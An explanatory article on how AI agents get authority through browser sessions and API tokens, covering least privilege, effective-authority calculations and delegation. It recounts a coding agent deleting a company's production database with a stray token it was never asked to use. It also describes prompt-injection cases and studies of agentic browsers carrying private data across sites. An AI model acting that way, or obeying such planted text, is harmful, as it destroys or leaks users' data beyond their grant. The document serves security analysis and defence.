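# How much access to give an AI agent: signed-in browser sessions and narrowly scoped API credentials

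## How an AI agent comes to act with someone's authority

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a mailbox or filling in a web form. The program carries out the action through a tool or a browser, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. People use agents to sort mail, book travel, write and run code, and update business records. Much of this work happens inside someone's account, so the agent needs that person's access to do it.

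A user can provide that access in two common ways. She can let the agent work in a web browser where she has already signed in to her accounts, or she can give it a credential for an API, the interface through which a program calls a service's operations without using its web pages. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof that a request is authorised, such as a password, cookie, token or key. Some API credentials authorise only certain operations, and the stated limit is called the credential's scope.

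### The loop and the parties to it

A language model by itself produces only text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to action. The program that runs the model, called the host, gives it a list of tools with descriptions. The model writes a structured call that names one tool and supplies its arguments. The host executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model may then call another tool or answer the user.

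A tool can query a database, run a command, send a message, click a button on a page, or do nearly anything else that software can do. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. The study counted 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which perform actions.

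According to the same review, each call involves up to four parties: the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the host that holds the credential, and the service that receives the request. A programmer decides an ordinary program's actions when writing the code, but an agent's model chooses them during the task, partly based on what it has just read.

The model doesn't need to read the credential. It writes the call, and the host adds the credential before sending the call. Hiding the credential keeps the model from leaking it, but the model still chooses every request that the host sends with it.

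### What a service checks when a request arrives

Saltzer and Schroeder described the basic model of an access check in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They imagine a wall around each object that needs its own protection, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard lets a visitor in only if something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. They compare objects behind the same wall to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of them.

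Modern services check a request in two steps. Authentication establishes whose credential came with the request, and authorisation determines whether that credential permits the requested operation. The OpenID Foundation maintains standards for signing in to websites. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the foundation, describes the full question a service faces as whether this agent may perform this action, for this person or organisation, at this time.

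A request often holds too little information for a service to tell whether the user wanted the action. South observes that services often cannot distinguish agents' actions from their users' actions. When an agent sends a request with the user's own credential, the service receives the same message whether the user clicked the button, the model clicked it on its own, or the model clicked it because of a sentence in someone's email. A site may guess from the speed of the clicks that software is sending the requests, but that doesn't show whether the user wanted the action.

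### One request with each kind of credential

**A session cookie.** Browsers reach websites through a protocol, HTTP, that treats each request largely on its own. Without some addition to it, a mail site would have to demand the user's password at every click. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, an internet standard for cookies, sets out the usual remedy. The user signs in once. The server stores a record of the sign-in under a hard-to-guess identifier and sends the identifier to the browser, which keeps it. When she next opens her inbox, the browser asks for the page and adds a line such as this one, from Barth's own example:

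`Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`

The server looks up the identifier, finds her record and returns her messages. This signed-in state is called a session, and while it lasts, the server treats each request with the cookie as hers. Barth mentions two weeks as a reasonable life for a session identifier. The browser decides whether to attach the cookie mainly by where the request is going. Barth warns that it may attach the cookie even when another site's page triggered the request, although newer browsers withhold some cookies in that situation.

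A browser usually holds sessions at many sites at once and runs code that those sites supply. The same-origin policy keeps the sites apart by stopping a page of one origin from reading or changing pages of another. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web page (roughly, the protocol, the server's name and the numbered channel on that server). A script on a recipe site therefore cannot read the bank statement open in the next tab, even though the same browser is signed in to the bank. Cookies follow a looser rule. Barth notes that all the ports of a host share them, whereas the same-origin policy treats each port as separate. The policy restricts pages and their scripts but not the person at the keyboard, who can read a figure on one site and type it into another.

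A program that works without a browser can instead use an **API key**, a long string that a service issues to an account holder, often from a settings page. Suppose a shop's bookkeeping program fetches exchange rates every morning. It sends a request with the key in a header. The service looks up which account the key belongs to, checks that the account may use this operation, and returns the rates without anyone signing in. Some keys authorise everything the account can do, while others have restrictions that the owner chose when creating them. Many stay valid until someone revokes them.

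**An OAuth token.** An API key works well when the program and the account have the same owner. OAuth is a standard for letting someone else's program into a user's account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) begins with the problems that arise if the user shares her password instead. The program has to store the password and gets more access than it needs, and she can't limit that access to part of her data or to a period of time. To shut the program out, she must change the password, which also shuts out every other program that uses it.

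Hardt's example is a user who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. In the usual version of the procedure, the printing service sends her browser to a server that the photo site trusts. She signs in there and approves the request. The printing service receives a short-lived code, exchanges it for an access token, and never learns her password. The token is a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion specification with the same main title, show how the program presents it:

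`Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM`

The photo site refuses a request with an "invalid token" error if the token has expired or been revoked, and with an "insufficient scope" error if the token is valid but its scope does not allow the operation. With a token for viewing, the printing service could fetch a photo but not delete one.

Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in any way that any other holder can. Anyone who copies a session identifier or a plain API key can likewise use it as the original holder could, unless the service adds further checks. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful, and the token in the specification's sample response lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. The same response includes a refresh token, a second credential that the program can use to obtain new access tokens as the old ones expire. A program given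 a one-hour token can therefore keep its access for as long as the refresh token works.

### A task to work with: the supplier's invoice

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice in her mail and put its due date in her calendar. This would take a person about two minutes, and it takes an agent a handful of turns through the loop. The model searches the mailbox for the supplier's name, reads the list of results, opens the most recent message that holds an invoice, and looks for the due date, which may be in an attachment. It then creates a calendar event on that date and tells the user what it has done.

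The assistant can act for the user without a new credential by operating her signed-in browser. The host passes the model each page as text or as a screenshot, and the model replies with clicks and keystrokes. The browser attaches the session cookies as it would for her, so the mail and calendar sites treat every request as hers.

The other way is to give the assistant one token for reading mail and another for creating calendar events. The model then sees no web pages. It has one tool for searching and reading messages and another for creating events, and the host attaches the matching token to each call. For a Google account, the mail token could carry the scope `gmail.readonly`, which Google describes as permission to view the user's messages and settings. Sending mail requires a different scope. For the calendar, Nylas, a company whose software connects applications to mail and calendar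 accounts, lists `calendar.events` as the scope it requests for reading and writing events. Google describes its event-editing scope as permission to view and edit events on all of the user's calendars, so a token meant for creating events may also let the assistant view and change existing ones.

Under both arrangements, the user makes the same request, and the model must decide which message is the latest invoice and which date on it is the due date.

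### The agent's own mistake and an attacker's text

An agent can make mistakes even when nobody intends harm. The supplier may have sent an invoice, a corrected invoice and a reminder, and the model may open the wrong one. It may read 3/4 as the third of April when the supplier meant the fourth of March. These errors occur within the task, and withholding access would not have prevented them, because the assistant needs permission to create an event to do the task at all. Other errors go beyond the task. The model might find an old calendar entry for the same supplier, mistake it for a duplicate and try to delete it. The deletion will succeed only if the credential allows it.

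The other danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. This is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the contents of her mail as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from quoted material. An attacker might send a message that looks like an invoice from the supplier and includes an instruction for any assistant that reads it to forward the ten most recent messages to an outside address. He needs only the user's email address and never obtains her password or token. If the model follows the instruction, the host sends the request with her valid credential, and the service forwards the messages if the credential allows it.

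Surapani and colleagues use the example of an inbox, which the agent has authority to read but which is also a source of hostile instructions in the bodies of messages. They describe such an injection as untrusted content that borrows the user's authority. They also cite earlier experiments in which injected text changed whether an application called an API or disclosed data. In the invoice task, the assistant cannot avoid this exposure because it has to read what other people have written to the user.

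The mail service cannot distinguish a forwarding request that an attacker prompted from one that the model sent in error, because both are correctly formed and carry a valid credential.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial also contains the standard advice for both dangers. They called it least privilege, meaning that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They say this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They compare it to the military rule of need-to-know.

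Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about programs on shared computers. Such a program's steps are in its code, so a careful person could work out in advance what access the job required. That is harder with an agent, which picks its steps as it goes, and South's white paper lists the tension between flexible agents and least privilege among the field's unsolved problems. Saltzer and Schroeder also saw their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves careful review, which may find that the problem is already accounted for or does not matter.

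For the invoice task, the assistant only needs to find one message, read it and its attachment, and create one event. Both setups give it more access than this. The mail token lets it read every message in the mailbox, and the signed-in browser also lets it reach anything else the user's sessions cover.

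## What an agent has been granted and what it can reach

A grant's footprint is the set of operations that the grant lets its holder perform. For the invoice assistant's mail token, these include searching the mailbox, reading every message and viewing the mailbox settings.

An agent can sometimes use its access to get more access. Its effective authority covers everything it can reach with the access its owner granted, plus everything it can reach with any further credentials it can find or obtain through that access. Suppose an assistant has only mail and calendar tools, and one of the user's messages contains the password to her company's accounting system. The password adds nothing to the assistant's authority, because neither tool can sign in to that system. If the user also gives the assistant a browser, it can sign in with the password, and its effective authority then includes the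 company's accounts.

The owner may have meant to allow much less than this, as she did in the invoice task. She may misjudge the footprint because she doesn't know what a token allows, which she can correct by reading the service's documentation. She may also misjudge the effective authority because she doesn't know what the agent will find in the places it can read, and to correct that she has to search her own files and mail.

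### Working out effective authority

Working out what an agent can reach starts with a list of the credentials the owner granted and any access that needs no password, such as permission to read a folder. The next step is to list every operation this access allows, and to add any new credentials the agent could read or obtain through those operations. These may allow more operations, which may lead to more credentials, so the process repeats until it adds nothing new.

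In symbols, let C₀ be the credentials granted. For any collection of credentials C, let F(C) be the operations that the collection allows, and N(C) the credentials that an agent could read or obtain through those operations. Each round computes

Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ N(Cₙ)

where ∪ means putting the two collections together. When Cₙ₊₁ is the same as Cₙ, the effective authority is F(Cₙ). The process must stop, because the agent can reach only so many accounts. Some credentials can create further tokens for the same account, but these need no extra rounds if they allow nothing new.

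Each round has to consider the whole collection at once. For example, a folder might hold an encrypted key, and a mailbox might hold the passphrase that unlocks it. Someone who checked them separately would miss that together they give the agent a usable key.

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a coding agent to fix the layout of a product page. She gives it an isolated workspace with an internet connection, where it can perform three operations: reading the site's code, changing it and running commands. One of the files, an old script that used to send order confirmations, contains a key to the shop's mailbox. The key allows four operations: searching, reading, sending and deleting mail.

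The shop's web host and its domain registrar (the company that registers its web address) both send password-reset links to that mailbox. The agent could request a link on each company's public sign-in page, open it from the mailbox and set a new password. Say the host account allows six operations and the registrar account five. The host's settings page also displays the password to the customer database, which allows four more operations. The database contains no further credentials.

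| Round | Credential added | Where the agent gets it | Operations added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Code workspace | The owner grants it | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Mailbox key | Old script in the code folder | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | Web host password | Reset link in the mailbox | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | Registrar password | Reset link in the mailbox | 5 | 18 |
| 3 | Database password | Host's settings page | 4 | 22 |
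| 4 | None | | 0 | 22 |

The owner granted the agent 3 operations, but it can reach 22, including deleting her customers' records. The other 19 all depend on the key in the old script. If she revokes that key, the total falls to 3. If she replaces it with one that can only send mail, which is all the script ever needed, the total is 4, because the agent can no longer read the reset links. If she leaves the key alone but the registrar also requires a code from her phone, the total is 17. She can compare these totals to decide which repair to make first.

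The counts are useful for comparing versions of one setup, but they don't measure danger, because deleting the database and searching the mailbox count as one operation each. They cover only what the agent could do, not how likely it is to do it. If the owner has forgotten where any of her credentials are, the true figure is higher than the count. The counts also leave out flaws in the software and any access the agent might gain by getting someone else to approve it.

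### Permission and authority

In a capability system, a program can use an object only if it holds an unforgeable reference to that object. Capability security researchers distinguish a program's permissions, which are what the access rules let it do directly, from its authority, which is everything it can cause, including through other programs that act on its requests.

Suppose the shop's agent has no permission to change the live site, but a separate deployment program publishes whatever appears in the code folder. The agent can then change the live site by editing a file in that folder, so it has some of the power that the deployment program's password gives, even though it never sees the password. A calculation of effective authority should count such a password as obtained, at least for the operations that the other program will perform on request.

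Permission settings can therefore be a poor guide to what an agent can do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, in 13 configurations. It lists 599 outcomes that require authority, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a file of credentials. For each configuration and outcome, it identifies the smallest groups of participants that could cause the outcome. The participants are the user, the agent and, in some configurations, a second model that reviews requests.

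OpenCode has a Build setting for ordinary work and a Plan setting mainly for planning, in which the main agent can't use the ordinary file-editing tool. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could reach the same 537 of the 599 outcomes in both settings, each without the user's participation. Plan leaves the agent a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and those commands can also change files. Gemini CLI's Plan setting removes the shell as well, and its agent can reach only 76 of the outcomes.

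The name of Codex's Full Access setting can also mislead. The setting reached 599 outcomes, only two more than the settings that ask for approval. The main difference is how much the agent can do alone. With approvals on, 279 of the 597 outcomes needed the user or a reviewing model to take part, whereas under Full Access the agent could reach all 599 by itself. A complete description of an agent's authority therefore has to include which operations it can perform only if someone else agrees.

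These figures are shares of a list the researchers wrote themselves, and a different list would give different shares. They also describe what each system's rules allow, not how often an agent does it. The comparison between OpenCode's two settings depends less on the list, because it rests on a fact about the shell.

### The deletion at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential that did not match.

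By Crane's account, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for an API token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains for PocketOS's services. He writes that he did not know the token worked for all of Railway's API, and that Railway did not warn him when he created it.

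The agent then sent a single request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a volume. The API required no confirmation. The volume held the production data that customers were using, and Crane says deleting it took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they appeared to be gone too. The most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

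On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This reply, which got a lot of press attention, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards. The deletion request is better established, since Crane and Railway both published it.

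Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. They disagree about whether Crane could have created a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed". He says the token covered Crane's whole account, the widest scope available, and concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear.

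Railway's documentation supports part of each claim. Its *Public API* page lists account tokens, workspace tokens for one team's resources, and project tokens for a single environment within one project, so Crane was wrong that a token could not be limited by environment or resource. But these limits only restrict which resources a token can reach, and the page lists no limit on what the holder can do to them. Months after the deletion, a Railway user, dimau, asked for a read-only token to give to an agent in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The accepted answer was that Railway has none.

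A project token for staging could not have reached the production volume. But if the domains belonged to production services, Crane would have needed a production token, and Railway's list doesn't describe one that can manage domains but not delete volumes. Railway does offer finer control through OAuth, which has viewer, member and admin access levels. OAuth is mainly for applications that act on behalf of a Railway user, though, and Crane was using a token with a command-line tool.

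When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had not told him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back with all its data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), says that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both put the restoration at 30 minutes once they were in contact.

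According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. The deletion request also removed the records of the ordinary backups, so they looked unavailable on PocketOS's screen. Crane had good reason to believe they were gone, because Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The warning was still there in August 2026.

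Before the PocketOS deletion, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Customers could lose data this way without an agent. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer with two conflicting volumes used the same API operation and deleted the wrong one. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked for the data back, and a Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

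Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API now also have a 48-hour delay, and cited the PocketOS deletion as the reason. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays backup deletion too, and will review how it presents the choice of token. The delay makes a mistaken deletion much less harmful if someone notices in time. It does not reduce the token's footprint, so an agent that found a similar token today could still request the deletion.

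The reports conflict on several details. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. In Crane's account, he had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup, with large gaps in their data. Leib places the deletion on Saturday, but Crane's text puts it on Friday afternoon. Leib also describes Cursor as Railway's product, although a separate company makes it. The recovery date is unclear too. Leib says Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April, but the message that Tom's Hardware reproduces is dated 27 April.

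Both main accounts come from interested parties. Crane was in a dispute with Railway and had contacted lawyers, and Railway was defending a product it sells to people who use agents. But they agree on the facts that matter most for effective authority. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, the token was in a file it could read, and the token covered the whole account.

One round of the calculation is enough to explain the incident. The agent began with access to files and the ability to send requests over the internet. The first round adds the token, which brings every operation that Crane himself could perform through Railway's API. Crane had misjudged both the footprint of the token and the reach of the agent. Limiting the token to managing domains would have prevented this deletion even if the agent had found it, and so would keeping the broad token somewhere the agent could not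 read.

PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions. Such rules may make a harmful request less likely, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a warning in a prompt removes none of an agent's effective capabilities.

### How authority passes from one agent to another

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents. A coding agent may start a second agent to search the files, and the second may start a third. Each agent needs some authority, which passes down the chain from the user. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that authority cannot grow along such a chain if every step narrows it or leaves it the same.

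Muruaga's model gives each participant a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions that it may not perform (X). A new agent receives only what its parent's scope and the scope of its own role have in common. The rule for combining the two scopes is

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

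The intersection (∩) contains only what appears in both sets, so a new agent can never have resources, actions or data classes that its parent lacks. The prohibitions from both scopes apply to the new agent, including all of its parent's. If an agent with access to mail and calendars starts another whose role covers calendars and bank records, the new agent gets access only to calendars.

The model also includes a damage budget. Each resource has a number between 0 and 1 for the harm its misuse could do, and the budget caps the total for the chain. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and the resource's number fits within the remaining budget. According to the theorem, an agent can reach only resources that its parent can also reach.

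The proof has two steps. First, under the rule for combining scopes, the new agent's scope contains only resources that are also in its parent's. Second, the new agent has no more budget left than its parent, because its ceiling is no higher and everything the parent has already spent counts against it. Any resource that fits within the new agent's remaining budget therefore also fits within its parent's. The same argument applies to each later agent in the chain.

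The total access an agent has used must carry over to any new agent it starts, or the first agent could get around its limit by delegating. Suppose the limit is 1.0, each use of the mailbox adds 0.4, and each use of the calendar adds 0.1. After using the mailbox twice, an agent is at 0.8, so it can still use the calendar but not the mailbox. If it could start a new agent with a total of zero, the new agent could open the mailbox again.

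The mathematics is simple and holds for any system that meets the conditions, but meeting them in a real system is harder. Software outside the model has to calculate each new scope, and every action has to pass through that software before it takes effect. The proof also assumes that an attacker cannot tamper with the software. Muruaga also tested an implementation on 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps.

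A common failure is to record a delegation without narrowing it. Token exchange, an extension to OAuth, can list in a token each party that has acted in a delegation chain. Muruaga notes that such a record does not itself reduce the authority at each step. It can help an investigator find out which agent made a request, but the last agent in the chain may have had as much power as the first.

Agents can also start other agents with as much authority as their own. Chen and colleagues found that this was possible in all three of Codex's settings. This is consistent with Muruaga's theorem, which allows a step to leave authority unchanged, but the extra step does not protect the user. In OpenCode, a Plan agent without permission to use the file-editing tool can hand work to an agent that has it, although the Plan agent could already change files through the shell. In the ordinary settings, Gemini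 CLI's investigator agent has less authority than the main agent, so current products can give a second agent narrower authority.

A third way to break the condition is to hand over a credential that isn't bound by the giver's own limits. Under Railway's *Access groups*, a company can restrict a workspace member to certain projects, but a workspace token reaches all the workspace's resources, and Railway tells customers they can share it with teammates. If a restricted member receives the token and puts it where her agent can read it, the agent can reach projects that she cannot open under her own name. Railway's OAuth tokens stay within the giver's limits, as the theorem requires. According to Railway's *Scopes and user consent*, an application that requests admin access from a member gets only a member's access.

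Stray credentials cause the most trouble because the theorem covers only authority that passes down the chain. The token at PocketOS was in a file, outside any chain. An agent with a shell can send such a token straight to the service, which checks the token but has no information about the limits the user set for the agent. Even narrowing the agent's assigned scope perfectly would not have stopped the request unless something had also blocked the agent from reading the file or contacting Railway directly.

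Narrowing still helps when a new agent starts with no more credentials than its parent and can find nothing that its parent could not. Each round of the search used to calculate effective authority then gives it no more than its parent would get, so its effective authority is no larger. The second condition fails easily when the new agent runs on a different machine. For example, a parent agent working in a clean workspace might send one small job, with a very narrow grant, to a build server where an engineer once saved an account token. The new agent could use that token to reach far more than its parent can, despite its narrower grant.

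## What a signed-in browser gives an agent

An agent that works in a user's own browser starts with a credential for every site where she is signed in. Even if she only wants the due date from one invoice, the agent's starting collection of credentials (C₀ in the calculation of effective authority) also includes the sessions for her bank, her employer's payroll site and a shop that stores her card number.

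An agent in a signed-in browser gets whatever sessions the user already has, not a set chosen for the task. She signed in to each site for her own reasons, and many sessions last for weeks, so the agent's access depends on which sites she has signed in to recently. Two people who give the same agent the same task may give it very different access. When a program asks for an OAuth token, the user sees a page that lists the access requested and can refuse, but a browser has no comparable list of what her sessions allow.

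### How much one session covers

A signed-in session lets the assistant do whatever the user may do at that site. The read-only mail token from the invoice task would let the assistant search and read messages. A session at the same mailbox would also let it send messages, delete them, or set up a rule that forwards all new mail to another address. The rule would keep working after the session ended.

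Sites require further proof of identity for some operations, even when the user is signed in. A bank may require a code from the user's phone before it pays a new recipient, and many sites ask for the current password before anyone can change it. These checks work only if the agent cannot get that proof. A code sent by email offers little protection when the mailbox is open in the same browser.

One session may also lead to others. Many sites let people sign in with a Google or Microsoft account, and someone already signed in to that account can often enter with a click or two and no password. The first round of the calculation can therefore add sites where the user isn't currently signed in.

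The service can do little to correct for any of this, because it often cannot tell the agent's requests from the user's. A mail provider might be willing to let agents read messages but want only people to delete them. It can apply that rule to a token, which it issued to a particular program, but a session cookie doesn't show whether the agent or the user sent a request. For the same reason, the provider's activity log records the agent's deletions as the user's.

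Only some browser agents start with the user's sessions. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements. An agent that runs as a browser extension uses the browser the user already has open, including its tabs and sessions. Other agents open a fresh browser on the user's computer, without the user's cookies or saved passwords, but can still reach the user's files. A remote agent runs in an isolated browser on someone else's machine and starts without the user's sessions or files.

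These differences can shrink with use. An agent in a fresh browser has to sign in before it can act in an account, but Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI's Operator, a remote agent, could preserve what the user had entered from one session to the next. If a remote browser keeps its sign-ins and she has signed in to six sites over a month, the agent can use six signed-in sessions.

### How information crosses from one site to another

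The sessions would be less dangerous together if the same-origin policy kept them apart for the agent as it does for scripts. With scripts, the policy is strict. Even the encrypted version of a page counts as a different origin from the unencrypted one, because its scheme is https and not http. The policy doesn't restrict the person at the keyboard, though, and an agent acts through the part of the browser that she uses. It can carry information between sites in four steps:

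1. The agent opens a page at the first site. The browser attaches the session cookie, and the site returns the user's private page.
2. The host passes the page to the model as text or a screenshot. Its contents are now in the agent's interaction history, the running record of instructions, observations and replies.
3. The agent opens a page at the second site. The history comes with it.
4. The model composes some text that includes a detail from the first page, and the host types it into a form on the second.

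No script on the second page requests data from the first, so the browser never compares the two origins. The browser treats the first step as a user opening a page and the last as a user typing. It tracks which origin each page came from, but a sentence in the history has no such label unless someone has built a system to add one.

To complete the invoice task the user asked for, the agent has to read a due date on the mail site and enter it on the calendar site. A browser that blocked all transfers between sites would make this impossible, but one that allowed them all would also let the agent put the user's ten most recent messages into a stranger's web form. Before agents, the person doing the copying judged which transfers were appropriate, and now the model has to.

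The steps can also happen as one. Web pages often display other pages, such as an advertisement, a map or a payment form, inside a container called an iframe, or frame. The same-origin policy keeps the frame and the page around it separate, but an agent that reads everything on the screen takes in both at once.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information leaks this way when nobody is attacking. The researchers placed a page with private details in a frame inside an outer page, then asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box on the outer page. The agent copied private details from the frame into the outer page in every run, with each of three models. When it instead visited the two pages one after the other, with no hostile text on either, the researchers saw no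 leaks.

The 100 per cent rate in the first result is less alarming than it sounds. The user had asked for a summary of everything on the page, so the agent arguably did as it was told, and she may not have known that part of the page belonged to another site. The second result is some reassurance about ordinary use, since it suggests that an agent moving between separate sites doesn't usually carry one site's data into another unless something prompts it to. But when the second page contained hostile text, all five browsers tested carried private data across in at least some runs.

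### Seven browsers in early 2026

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, University of Washington, 2026) compares how seven commercial agentic browsers handle this boundary. In late January and early February 2026, the researchers tested Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. They tested Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets its agent operate web pages.

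The researchers built their own test pages about someone called Alice. The outer page listed cats as an animal she liked, and a page in a frame inside it listed horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. An answer that mentioned horses meant the agent had read the frame. They ran the test once with both pages on the same origin and once with the frame on a different one.

Another page changed its text from cows to pigs if the browser held a certain cookie, which showed whether an agent saw the page as the user would. All seven agents saw the user's version, although Atlas in Agent Mode did so only in its "logged in" setting. Each agent therefore had the signed-in user's access when it read the web.

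| Browser agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks | Typed when the page's text told it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
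| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

A "yes" in the table means the agent performed the action at least once. The researchers recorded a "no" only after repeating the request at least three times in fresh chats. The table therefore doesn't show how often an agent performed an action, and a "no" may mean that the agent lacked the ability or that its model declined.

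Firefox's agent receives a page only when the user presses a button to summarise it, and Firefox leaves any frames out of the message it then composes, which the user can read in the chat window. The reason for the omission is less clear in Atlas without Agent Mode. It sometimes included text from frames in early trials but later consistently did not, which suggests to Roesner and Kohlbrenner that the model was technically able to include the text but refrained.

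To steal data from another origin, an attacker needs an agent that reads pages from both origins, can send data out, and follows instructions the attacker has planted. Four products met the first two conditions: Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. The researchers completed the theft only on Atlas. When the user asked for a summary, the agent followed a simplified injection on the outer page. It also summarised the frame and put the result in a form that was automatically submitted to the researchers' server.

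They also made the attack work in the other direction, so that a page in the frame stole from the page around it. This version is more worrying because a page with private information may well display an advertisement in a frame, whereas sites that hold private information usually refuse to appear inside someone else's page, or the browser withholds their cookies there.

In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the study found the preconditions for an attack but no working attack. All three agents refused when asked to do whatever the page instructed, and one said its security protocols forbade it. The researchers had not tried to write a sophisticated injection, and they point out that others regularly publish new ones. Their evidence doesn't show that anyone could have robbed users of these products in February, but they found nothing in the browser that would have kept the sites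 apart once an injection succeeded. The separation between a user's accounts then depends on how well the model resists hostile text.

The researchers found that some agents could do more than read and type. Claude for Chrome could run its own scripts in any page, including inside frames from other origins. Both it and Atlas in Agent Mode could read a filled-in password that the screen showed as dots. A session normally doesn't reveal the password behind it. Reading the password extends an agent's effective authority because the password works in any browser and outlasts the session. However, the researchers had switched on Claude for Chrome's "Act without asking" setting, so some of its results describe a permissive configuration.

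An agent's memory carries information between sites over a longer period. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet about Alice's animals, and it listed seven that it had read about earlier on different sites. They describe how a fraudster could exploit this memory without injection. If a user has visited a fake copy of her bank's site and later asks the agent for the bank's telephone number, it may give her the fraudster's number.

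The researchers gave all the companies more than 60 days' notice. By their account, Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, while OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. When the paper came out, they had not heard from Anthropic, Firefox or Perplexity. According to the University of Washington's news article about the study, Perplexity also declined the report. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes one of the seven products, paid for part of the research.

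OpenAI's objection is partly fair, since the paper itself calls the injection simplified. But it doesn't affect the finding that Atlas read one origin and typed what it found into another. Wang and colleagues later supplied much of what OpenAI said was missing. In their tests, which also used synthetic pages, the user gave Atlas only harmless instructions, but hostile text on the second page still got the agent to copy private data there in about two-thirds of 150 runs.

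OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that it would stop working on 9 August 2026 and that its agent functions would move to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, reads this as a change of strategy and not a retreat from browsers. The February results can't be assumed to apply to the new products. OpenAI says the desktop app supports multiple tabs and signing in to accounts, so it is still unclear what its agent can carry between them.

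The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, and Kohlbrenner told the university that these browsers "aren't ready for the public". In an FAQ for users, last updated on 15 April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the milder advice to be cautious, especially with Claude for Chrome. They rate Brave, Edge and Firefox as safer, and the agents in these browsers can also do the least.

### From a public comment to a one-time password

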